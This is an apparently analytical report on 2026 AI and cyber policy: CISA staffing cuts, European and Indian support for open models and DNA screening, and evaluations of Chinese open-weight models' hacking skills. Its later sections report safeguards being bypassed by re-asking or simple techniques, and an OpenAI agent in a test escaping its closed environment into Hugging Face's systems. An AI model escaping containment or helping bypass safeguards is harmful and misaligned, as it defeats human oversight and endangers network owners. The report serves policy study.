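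Some cyber defence work is duplicated, but the administration's argument is strongest for organisations that need CISA least. A large bank has its own security team, a financial ISAC and several regulators, and would probably manage without a CISA adviser. A water company with twenty employees has far fewer alternatives.

The administration has a better argument based on past staffing. CISA had 2,102 employees in September 2020 and 2,392 a year later, so its workforce in March 2026 was about the same size as five years earlier. The agency functioned then, and Congress had not always thought it needed 3,400 people. But CISA had taken on more work since 2021, and an agency that loses a third of its staff in 18 months also loses knowledge that a smaller, stable agency would have kept.

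None of these reasons concerned AI. The administration did not argue that better AI tools had reduced the need for CISA or that companies could now take over its work.

### The evidence of harm

Critics say the administration weakened CISA just as attacks were becoming easier. House Democrats, led by Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, made this argument in an August 2026 letter asking for an investigation. The same week, federal agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to attack critical infrastructure. Dozens of states and senior members of Congress have also said the cuts endanger local governments.

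CISA has already lost about 1,100 employees, several senior officials and the organiser of its ransomware warnings, and it has had no confirmed director since the end of the Biden administration. Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, was removed in February 2026 after a series of scandals, and Nick Andersen took over. States lost federal money for their information-sharing centre. The complaints about slower service are weaker evidence, because they are second-hand and come from people who want the service restored, but one would expect delays after losses of this size.

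Nobody has shown that a particular attack succeeded because CISA was short of staff. Proving it would be hard, because investigators would need to know that CISA before the cuts would have spotted the attack, reached the victim in time and persuaded it to act. The August warning is evidence that the danger was growing, but not that the cuts had caused damage. Fears that hackers would disrupt the November 2026 elections were reasonable, but they were predictions.

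CISA probably has better evidence. It could compare, before and after the departures, how many ransomware warnings it sent, how quickly it reached victims, and how long utilities waited for an adviser. If those numbers held steady, the administration would have a good argument that CISA had been overstaffed.

Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. The GAO told Greig in August that it was still deciding whether and when to do so.

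### Plans to rebuild

By early 2026 the administration accepted that CISA had gaps to fill. Andersen planned to hire about 300 people, and Mullin later said the department would rebuild the agency over the following year. If CISA hired all 300 and nobody left, it would have about 2,585 employees, still 810 fewer than in September 2024.

Congress gave CISA $20 million for hiring, divided equally between five programmes, including searching networks for intruders, managing software flaws and advising organisations in the field. If each new employee costs $200,000 a year, the money would pay for about 100. CISA would have to pay for the other 200 or so of the 300 hires from its general operations budget, which has money available because so many posts are empty.

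The White House asked Congress to eliminate 867 posts in the same spring that Andersen was planning to recruit. The two plans were numerically compatible, because the reduced number of posts was still larger than the actual workforce. But the proposed cut made the jobs less attractive, since good security engineers have other offers and little reason to join an agency whose next budget may eliminate their post.

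On 26 October 2026 CISA published a new strategy, *CISA 2030*, which covers national cyber defence, infrastructure security and resilience. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* that most of its ten pages reaffirm what the agency already does. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* that CISA promised to equip advisers in its ten regional offices and improve the security of the computers that control industrial equipment. Critics told Starks that the budget cuts had hit many of the areas the strategy emphasises.

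CISA will begin reviewing its main services within 60 days of the strategy's publication, by 25 December, and then spend 180 days making changes. Reviewing services before changing them is sensible for an agency with fewer people, though it would have been more useful before the staff left. The strategy mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*.

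### Did the cuts contradict the Action Plan?

The plan named CISA only in connection with the agency's playbooks, but CISA also has the expertise for the jobs the plan gave to Homeland Security, such as setting up the AI-ISAC and writing guidance on AI weaknesses.

These tasks need dozens of people, not hundreds. CISA published its guidance on AI in industrial equipment after many of the departures. With more than 2,000 employees, it could probably have finished the playbooks and the AI-ISAC too if its leaders had made them a priority.

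Other organisations, such as NIST and the existing industry centres, could do some of this work, and AI tools may reduce the number of analysts needed to sort reports or scan networks. The plan was compatible with a smaller CISA if judged only by its list of tasks.

The plan's purpose was harder to reconcile with the cuts. The plan offered infrastructure owners information, but a small water company that receives a warning about an AI system may need to ask someone whether it uses that system, or how to switch it off safely. The administration was losing field staff, had stopped paying for the states' centre and wanted to remove most of the division responsible for working with industry.

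The timing only partly supports this criticism. Trump had asked for the 2026 cuts, and many employees had left, before the White House published the plan in July 2025. Officials may have written the plan without adjusting a budget that another office had already prepared. But the White House had time to match its budget to its promises before the 2027 request, which came eight months after the plan, and it still asked Congress to eliminate 120 of the 145 posts responsible for CISA's partnerships.

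Two months after the 2027 budget request, Trump's executive order of June 2026 told CISA to help hospitals and utilities get security tools, but provided no money for the work. Congress had also given the agency more to do, including a briefing on how infrastructure operators would cope if their AI systems failed. The 300 planned hires would replace just over a quarter of the people who had left.

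## Did other governments support open models and fund defences together?

In 2024 and 2025, France, the European Union and India all supported open models and had some kind of defensive programme. The EU came closest to joining the two. Its proposed Biotech Act would require officials to respond when AI models become biologically dangerous, and it lists stronger biodefence as one possible response. The act was still a proposal in early December 2026, and it relies on duties for companies and has no budget of its own for screening.

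### France and the Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Two organisations launched there. Current AI would pay for AI tools and data that anyone can use, and Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) would help websites find and remove harmful material.

Current AI began with $400 million. Its funders include the French government, Google, Salesforce and several American foundations, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The news report *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* adds Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. The $400 million combines public, corporate and charitable money, so it does not show how much France spent. Open-source tools are only one of Current AI's aims, which also include better access to datasets.

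Fortune (2025) called Current AI's first $400 million an endowment and reported a target of $2.5 billion over five years. If Current AI spent the $400 million evenly over those five years, it could give out $80 million a year. If it kept the money invested and spent 5% a year, as many American foundations do, it could give out $20 million a year. There is no clear public total for the grants it had paid by December 2026.

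ROOST had a much smaller budget and no apparent government funder. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord had raised more than $27 million. ROOST's own figure for its initial funding, given in François's *Launching ROOST*, is $28 million. ROOST's first purpose was to give small companies free software for identifying, reviewing and reporting child sexual abuse material.

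ROOST's tools address the harm from open image models that the NTIA found in 2024. A website that detects a harmful image can block it whichever model produced it. But ROOST does not count as defensive investment by a government, because companies and charities paid for it and France only hosted its launch.

In July 2026 ROOST also released an early version of a tool that stops chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves, according to Mila (2026), the Canadian research institute that built it with ROOST. The tool may protect many children, but it is a safeguard inside the chatbot and would not stop deliberate misuse.

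France's safety institute, INESIA, opened ten days before the summit. The government formed it from existing bodies, including the national cyber-security agency, without creating a new legal entity. It mainly evaluates AI systems, so little of its work counts as defensive investment.

About 60 countries signed the summit's closing statement, which called for AI to be open, safe and secure but did not say that openness creates a need for defences. Britain and the United States refused to sign, and the British government complained that the text did not adequately address national security.

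France only loosely passes the document test, because its summit endorsed both openness and security in general terms. It fails the argument test, and it fails most of the money test because it helped fund Current AI but left the summit's main defensive project to private donors.

### How the EU's AI Act treats open models

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

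Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and basic information about the model. A non-profit that releases a small language model this way must still deal with copyright and describe its training data, but it avoids much of the paperwork.

The European Commission interpreted the exemption narrowly in its July 2025 guidelines. A developer loses it by charging for the model, limiting it to non-commercial use or restricting access based on users' size. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama would not qualify.

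The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, even if it publishes the weights.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with almost four times the threshold amount of computation. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's V3, on which the company built R1, well below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model that falls below it, but only after noticing the danger. NTIA had warned of the same weakness in limits based on a model's size.

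The preamble to the EU's AI Act reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published model. It says that developers may find it harder to comply after an open-source release, and gives this as a reason to tell the Commission early about a model that is likely to pose systemic risk. This is closer to an explicit argument about open release than anything in the British documents or the US Action Plan. But it leads only to closer supervision of the developer, and the act does not strengthen what a malicious user might attack.

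### European money for open models and cyber defence

The Commission also funds open models directly. In February 2025 a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres started OpenEuroLLM, which aims to build open language models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for putting digital technology to use. The project runs until 2028.

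That is more than Britain's £500,000 of computing time for open-source developers, but less than a third of what NSF has promised Ai2. It is enough to build useful models in languages that American companies serve badly, but not a model that competes with the best.

The Digital Europe Programme also funds cyber security, for which the Commission planned €390 million between 2025 and 2027. One call, in June 2025, included €30 million to protect hospitals and other healthcare providers, 1.5 times what the programme gave OpenEuroLLM. The hospital funding was mainly a response to years of ransomware attacks, and the Commission did not connect it with open models. Still, one programme funding both open models and defences is stronger evidence of joint support than two announcements from different ministries.

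After COVID, the European Commission set up HERA, an authority that prepares for health emergencies, and expected it to spend about €6 billion between 2022 and 2027. This biodefence money counts as defensive investment, but officials set the amount before ChatGPT was released.

### The proposed rules on DNA screening

The Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. Most of it is meant to help European biotechnology companies grow, for example by speeding up clinical trials and permits for factories. One part covers "biotechnology products of concern", such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens.

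The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) gives two reasons for EU-wide rules. Wider access to biotechnology makes misuse more likely, and differences between national rules raise costs and let some companies compete without screening. American suppliers make the second argument when they ask Congress for a law.

Companies that sell the products would have to check whether a customer has a legitimate need, refuse suspicious orders and report them. A private firm in Milan would therefore face the same check as a university, whereas the US policy of November 2026 binds only recipients of federal research money. The proposal also covers benchtop synthesisers and provides for audits and test purchases. An inspector could pose as a customer and order part of a dangerous virus to see whether the company ships it.

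The proposal also links screening to AI models. The Commission would appoint an advisory group of up to 25 experts in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI. If the group suspected that a model covered by the AI Act posed a biological systemic risk, it would have to tell the Act's panel of scientists, which could alert the regulators.

Another article would require the Commission to monitor the risk from "AI models in biological applications" and propose ways to reduce it, "including boosting biodefence capabilities or regulation". If the advisory group issued a formal alert, the Commission and the national governments would have to act on it.

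If a laboratory published the weights of a protein-design model and researchers then found that it could redesign a toxin to evade screening software, regulators could not withdraw the model. Under the Biotech Act, the advisory group could issue an alert, and the Commission could then change its guidance on which sequences are of concern or propose money for treatments. The US Action Plan did not give officials a similar task.

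The proposal therefore passes half of the argument test, because it gives advances in AI as a reason to improve defences and makes acting on that reason a duty for officials. It does not distinguish open models from closed ones or present better screening as something that makes open release acceptable. The EU could make that connection more directly, because the AI Act already identifies for regulators which models are open. Neither text calls for regulators to consider open release when they decide how much defence Europe needs.

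### Who would pay, and when

The European Parliament's summary of the proposed *European Biotech Act* lists biodefence among the act's aims but gives no sum for it. Biotechnology projects could draw on part of a proposed €20.4 billion for health, biotechnology, agriculture and the bioeconomy between 2028 and 2034. The EU's medicines and food-safety agencies would get more staff, mainly to help companies bring products to market.

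Suppliers would pay to screen their orders, and national authorities would pay for inspectors. Countries that already regulate biotechnology closely could probably check screening during their existing inspections. Others might do very little, and a malicious customer would need only one supplier in a country without checks.

The proposal has moved slowly. On 16 June 2026, health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, but held only a first debate on the regulation that contains the screening rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the regulation, Vytenis Povilas Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke, had written a draft report by the summer, and the Parliament has published at least 857 proposed changes to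 it.

Some of the changes would strengthen support for industry. AseBio (2026), the Spanish biotechnology association, notes that the draft would require EU programmes to support biotechnology, where the Commission had written that they "may" do so. This would widen the gap between the act's two aims, because the duty to inspect industry is unfunded.

The Parliament voted on the micro-organism rules in late November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026). *GM microbes* (2026), by the campaign group Save Our Seeds, reports that negotiations with governments on the rules will start on 7 December. These rules do not cover DNA orders. Neither the Parliament nor the governments appear to have agreed a position on the screening regulation, so it is unlikely to become law before 2027. Companies would then normally have time to prepare, so the American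 policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, may well come first.

European and American rules could reinforce each other, since many suppliers sell in both markets. Hopkins recommends basing US requirements on international ISO standards, which would make it easier for one screening system to meet both sets of rules.

### India and Canada

India paid for open models and safety research through a single programme with a published budget. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. A crore is ten million. The mission allocated the largest share, ₹4,563 crore, to computing power and ₹1,971 crore to a centre that would develop Indian AI models. It allocated ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total, to "Safe and Trusted AI".

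The mission also supports models that are not open. Its clearest open project is BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that builds models for Indian languages and has promised to make them open source. The science ministry gave BharatGen ₹235 crore, and the mission later allocated it about ₹1,000 crore, almost fifty times the mission's whole safety budget.

Some of the safety money pays for defence. Three of the five projects in the second round of awards dealt with detecting deepfakes, including fake voices and forged evidence. A court or a bank could use such a detector to check recordings made with any model, though detectors tend to become less reliable as new models appear. Other projects aim to improve the models themselves, by studying bias or ways to make a model forget data. In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute that would link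 universities and other bodies, supported through the same part of the mission.

The government cut the mission's first-year budget from ₹552 crore to ₹173 crore and its second-year budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. After two years of the five-year programme, it had provided less than a tenth of the planned total. Slow purchasing of computing power explains part of the shortfall. The safety projects were so small that a shortage of money is unlikely to have held them back.

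India easily passes the document test and passes the money test on paper, but it fails the argument test. The mission treats safety as something Indian AI should have, and does not cite the release of open models as a reason to protect people from them.

Canada does not qualify as a government that both supported open models and funded defences. Its 2024 budget gave C$50 million over five years to a new AI safety institute and C$2 billion to computing power, but the computing money was for Canadian companies and researchers in general. Mila, which the Canadian and Quebec governments support, has helped ROOST build an open-source safety tool, but Canada would need a separate programme for open models to qualify.

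### Comparing the three cases

| | Support for open models | Defence | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Part of Current AI's $400 million | ROOST, with about $28 million of private money; INESIA, which mainly evaluates AI | Incidental: both launched around one summit |
| EU, existing programmes | Lighter duties under the AI Act; €20.6 million for OpenEuroLLM | €390 million planned for cyber security, 2025–2027 | Incidental: one fund pays for both |
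| EU, proposed Biotech Act | None | DNA screening by law, with no separate budget | Explicit between AI risk and biodefence, but not specific to open models |
| India | About ₹1,235 crore allocated to BharatGen | Part of a ₹20.46 crore safety budget | Incidental: both are in one mission |

An EU law can reach every supplier in 27 countries, and a later government cannot end it by cutting a budget line, which is how much of CISA's work ended. But companies do not have to follow a proposed law, and enforcing it once it passes still requires paying inspectors. Although India's deepfake projects are much smaller, they started more than a year before Europe could have a screening law.

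## Did the arrangement hold as open models grew stronger in 2026?

By early December 2026 the US government still let developers publish whatever open models they liked, as the Action Plan had promised. Chinese companies had released open models that could carry out large parts of a cyberattack unaided, and few of the promised defences were working. The companies and safety organisations that had welcomed the plan in 2025 still agreed about DNA screening but disagreed sharply about whether governments should limit which models people can publish.

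### The welcome in 2025

Partnership on AI reported that IBM's chief executive applauded the Action Plan's emphasis on open innovation and that Meta welcomed its support for investment. Both companies publish open-weight models, so they stood to gain from a government that promised not to interfere. The Open Source Initiative gave a more neutral account, listing the recommendations that open-source developers should follow. It had already supported NAIRR in joint comments with the Open Forum for AI. The only doubt it raised was how a smaller Education Department would carry out the recommendations on AI skills.

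Partnership on AI liked the endorsement of open models, but wanted policymakers to work out how businesses could adopt them safely, with developers and users sharing the responsibility. It also saw a need for independent checks on the AI systems that private companies sell. More than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions signed an alternative "People's AI Action Plan".

Safety organisations had feared a much worse plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* recounts its writer's expectation that the plan would ignore the risks of AI altogether. The White House instead backed research on how models work, kept CAISI's role, endorsed export controls on chips and called for DNA screening, which surprised many people. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which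 campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called it "at best a start".

Kleinman thought the White House had missed a chance to discuss the loss of human control over AI. Transformer pointed out that companies still had no duty to test their models, and that nobody knew how much money would follow.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #60* that encouraging American companies to publish dangerous open models would be bad policy, but that the plan mostly gave computing power to academics, who were unlikely to build leading models. The Center worried more that exporting American AI to allies would spread dangerous capabilities unless those countries adopted strong security standards.

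This reading of the plan's five actions on open models was fair, but it treated American developers as the main source of danger, and a year later the strongest open models were Chinese. None of these responses called for the government to increase its defences as open models improved.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the best American ones.

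CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method that examiners developed for grading students. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. On the published scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

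DeepSeek V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy, because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some non-public problems. CAISI tested hacking on a subset of 285 difficult challenges, and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve 32% of the full set, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June, was much closer to the leading models. CAISI (2026) judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. AISI also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but on a longer simulated attack it only reached the level of Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treated the simulated attack result as weaker evidence because it had fewer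 simulations than short tasks.

Open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a criminal who needs only one weak victim could try it on about 70 networks for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 resisted trick prompts better than other Chinese open models, but this protects the customers of a company that runs it more than it hinders an attacker, who can remove the safeguards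 from a private copy.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, giving defenders four days' notice before the planned date.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into working attacks. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, the last of which is running code of its choice on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

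The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here are the average results for the three groups of models that the institutes compared:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Best American closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

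The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given a way in. They switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers using those models would have got less help than the institutes measured.

Closed models improved sharply in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and in July AISI could not tell whether open models would make the same jump. Within weeks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 made part of that jump. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model.

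Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, says that the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. The model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and its scores on exploit tests more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the doubling in an evaluation published on 30 October, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A developer can therefore greatly improve a model's hacking ability in about two months, without paying to train a new model from scratch.

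Other testers agreed that GLM-5.3 led the open models, though it did not match the best closed ones. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Anthropic gave the most alarming account. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress this difference. But on 17 September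 CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Z.ai's own scores support this assessment.

If Anthropic is right, defenders had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the publication of a comparable open model in late August.

### The models and the defences on one calendar

The table sets each release beside the American defences that existed at the time.

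| Weights available | Model | State of the promised defences |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No AI-ISAC; DNA suppliers still vouched for themselves |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A two-week-old executive order told CISA to help hospitals and utilities, with no new money |
| Planned by 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The White House had announced Gold Eagle on 14 July |
| About 28 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | CISA had narrowed Gold Eagle to sorting reports of flaws; the new DNA policy was ten weeks away |

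The new screening rules will not take full effect until October 2027, more than 13 months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. CISA had lost a third of its staff before any of these models appeared. The AI-ISAC had apparently still not opened in December.

The delay in cyber defence matters more for judging the arrangement than the delay in screening rules, because the evaluators mostly tested hacking. Public evidence on what these models can do in biology is much thinner, so nobody can say how much harm the late screening rules have done.

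The government did better at testing models than at defending against attacks that use them. CAISI usually published its findings within about a month of a model's release, even though its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A bank that learns GLM-5.2 can write exploits may repair its software sooner, but a small water company with no security staff is unlikely to read the evaluation.

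### The agreement on DNA screening

On 3 June 2026 the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, two Washington think tanks, published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. Quartz (2026) reported that the signers included the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also signed. Leaders of American companies that make DNA signed as well, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

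Several signatories of the open letter on nucleic acid synthesis screening disagree about open models. Amodei wants the government to require safety tests for powerful models, whether open or closed. Sayash Kapoor argues for building resilience instead of restricting access to AI. In the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), Ben Brooks, another signatory, wrote that the letter had brought together "some unusual bedfellows".

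The letter's signatories could agree because screening leaves AI companies free to release what they like. The letter, which GEN printed in full, states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". It notes that AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence on present danger "genuinely mixed". Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said she signed because screening was a practical measure at a time when new tools were outpacing safeguards.

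The signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records of every order. Someone planning to build a virus could buy short, harmless-looking pieces from several companies so that no single order would raise concern. Investigators could later use the records to find out who had bought the pieces.

The letter's signatories did not mention open models or present screening as a condition of publishing them. They asked Congress to act during its current session. In November the White House adopted the record-keeping idea in its policy for federal grant-holders, but Congress does not appear to have passed a law covering private buyers.

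### Limits on a closed model

The only models that Washington is known to have restricted by compulsory order in 2026 were closed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not immediately separate foreign nationals from its other users, or did not want to risk a mistake, and shut off both models for every customer.

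*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic then gradually restored Fable 5 and offered Mythos 5 to American organisations.

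Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It wanted Congress to write it into law, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to the statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The Action Plan had called the release of a model, open or closed, a decision for its developer. The June order set that principle aside for a closed model, and could do so only because Anthropic had kept the weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days later, and no export order could have switched it off. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos 5, so the government was not ignoring an equal danger. But such orders are easiest to use against the companies that keep the most control over their models.

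Reviews before release remained legally voluntary. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government early access, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for about two weeks at the administration's request. A White House official insisted that companies needed no permission. By late July, officials had shared draft safety standards with the leading laboratories but had not published them, and Bloomberg had reported that they were considering an independent regulator.

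Members of Congress wanted firmer rules. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers cannot do this once they publish a model's weights, so the bill could amount to a ban on publishing the strongest models, depending on how it defines them. Lieu had co-led the House task force that in December 2024 found too little evidence to restrict open models. His co-chairman, Jay Obernolte, introduced a separate bill for federal oversight of the most advanced AI.

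### The dispute over open weights

In July the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, signed a letter urging it to preserve access to open weights. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models. Nvidia also had a financial interest in protecting its chip sales.

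On 27 July Nvidia and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools. They cited a recent break-in as evidence that defenders need open models. During a test for which OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, one of its agents had escaped from its closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Hugging Face's defenders helped contain the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai had published about a month earlier.

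The incident is good evidence that an open Chinese model can be useful in an emergency, but weaker evidence that open release helps defenders more than attackers. Unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face employs specialists who could put a new model to work quickly.

Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter. The Wilson Center described Amodei as repeatedly saying that open models are inherently unsafe. According to Lau and colleagues, his stated position was narrower. He opposed a categorical ban on open weights and favoured limiting China's access to chips, responding to attempts to copy American models through their outputs, and requiring safety tests for all "sufficiently capable" models. Fasano and colleagues also accepted that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

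OpenAI, which publishes some open-weight models, moved towards the same concern. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August about open models with hacking skills close to the best. In the article's view, Z.ai's release strengthened both sides, because the company cautiously waited for vetted partners to test the model but then published it for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic ask organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

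The Republican chairmen of two House committees joined the dispute on 20 November with a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The Record, a cyber-security news site, covered the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among others, as users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

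This would reduce the country's dependence on China, and perhaps the danger of hidden flaws in software that companies rely on. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because a criminal can download GLM-5.3 whether or not DoorDash uses it. It could also take a tool away from defenders at a power company unless American developers published something as good. The chairmen's call for American open models matters to security as well as to trade, but Congress would have to provide far more money than the one grant to Ai2.

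### Was defence never tried, or could it never keep pace?

Supporters of open models can argue that the government never properly tried to defend the country. It shrank CISA, provided no money for its June order and took until November to issue DNA rules that Trump had wanted by August 2025. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

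On this view, 2026 showed only that government announcements do not protect anyone. Kimi K3 succeeded against a small simulated network with deliberate weaknesses, and ordinary measures such as fixing flaws quickly and having staff watch for alarms might have stopped it. Restricting open models would punish universities and start-ups for the government's neglect without correcting it.

People who want limits on release answer that even a competent government would have been too slow. An open model matched some of the abilities of Mythos Preview within five months, less time than it takes to get a new programme through the federal budget. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But those flaws still have to be repaired, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 can look for any that haven't been.

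The case for limits also has a weakness, because Washington cannot forbid Z.ai or Moonshot to publish their models. American law could reach hosting sites such as Hugging Face, but copies would circulate elsewhere. Limits on American developers alone would not have delayed GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Tighter chip controls might slow their successors, and an agreement with China might do more, but neither would take back the models people already have.

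The events of 2026 better support the complaint about neglect, because most of the promised defences did not exist when the models arrived and so were never tested. That does not prove that better defences would have been enough. Much of the evidence comes from simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Tests on well-defended networks would show how much ordinary security still protects against an attacker with a strong open model, and whether a few months' warning is enough time to put that security in place.
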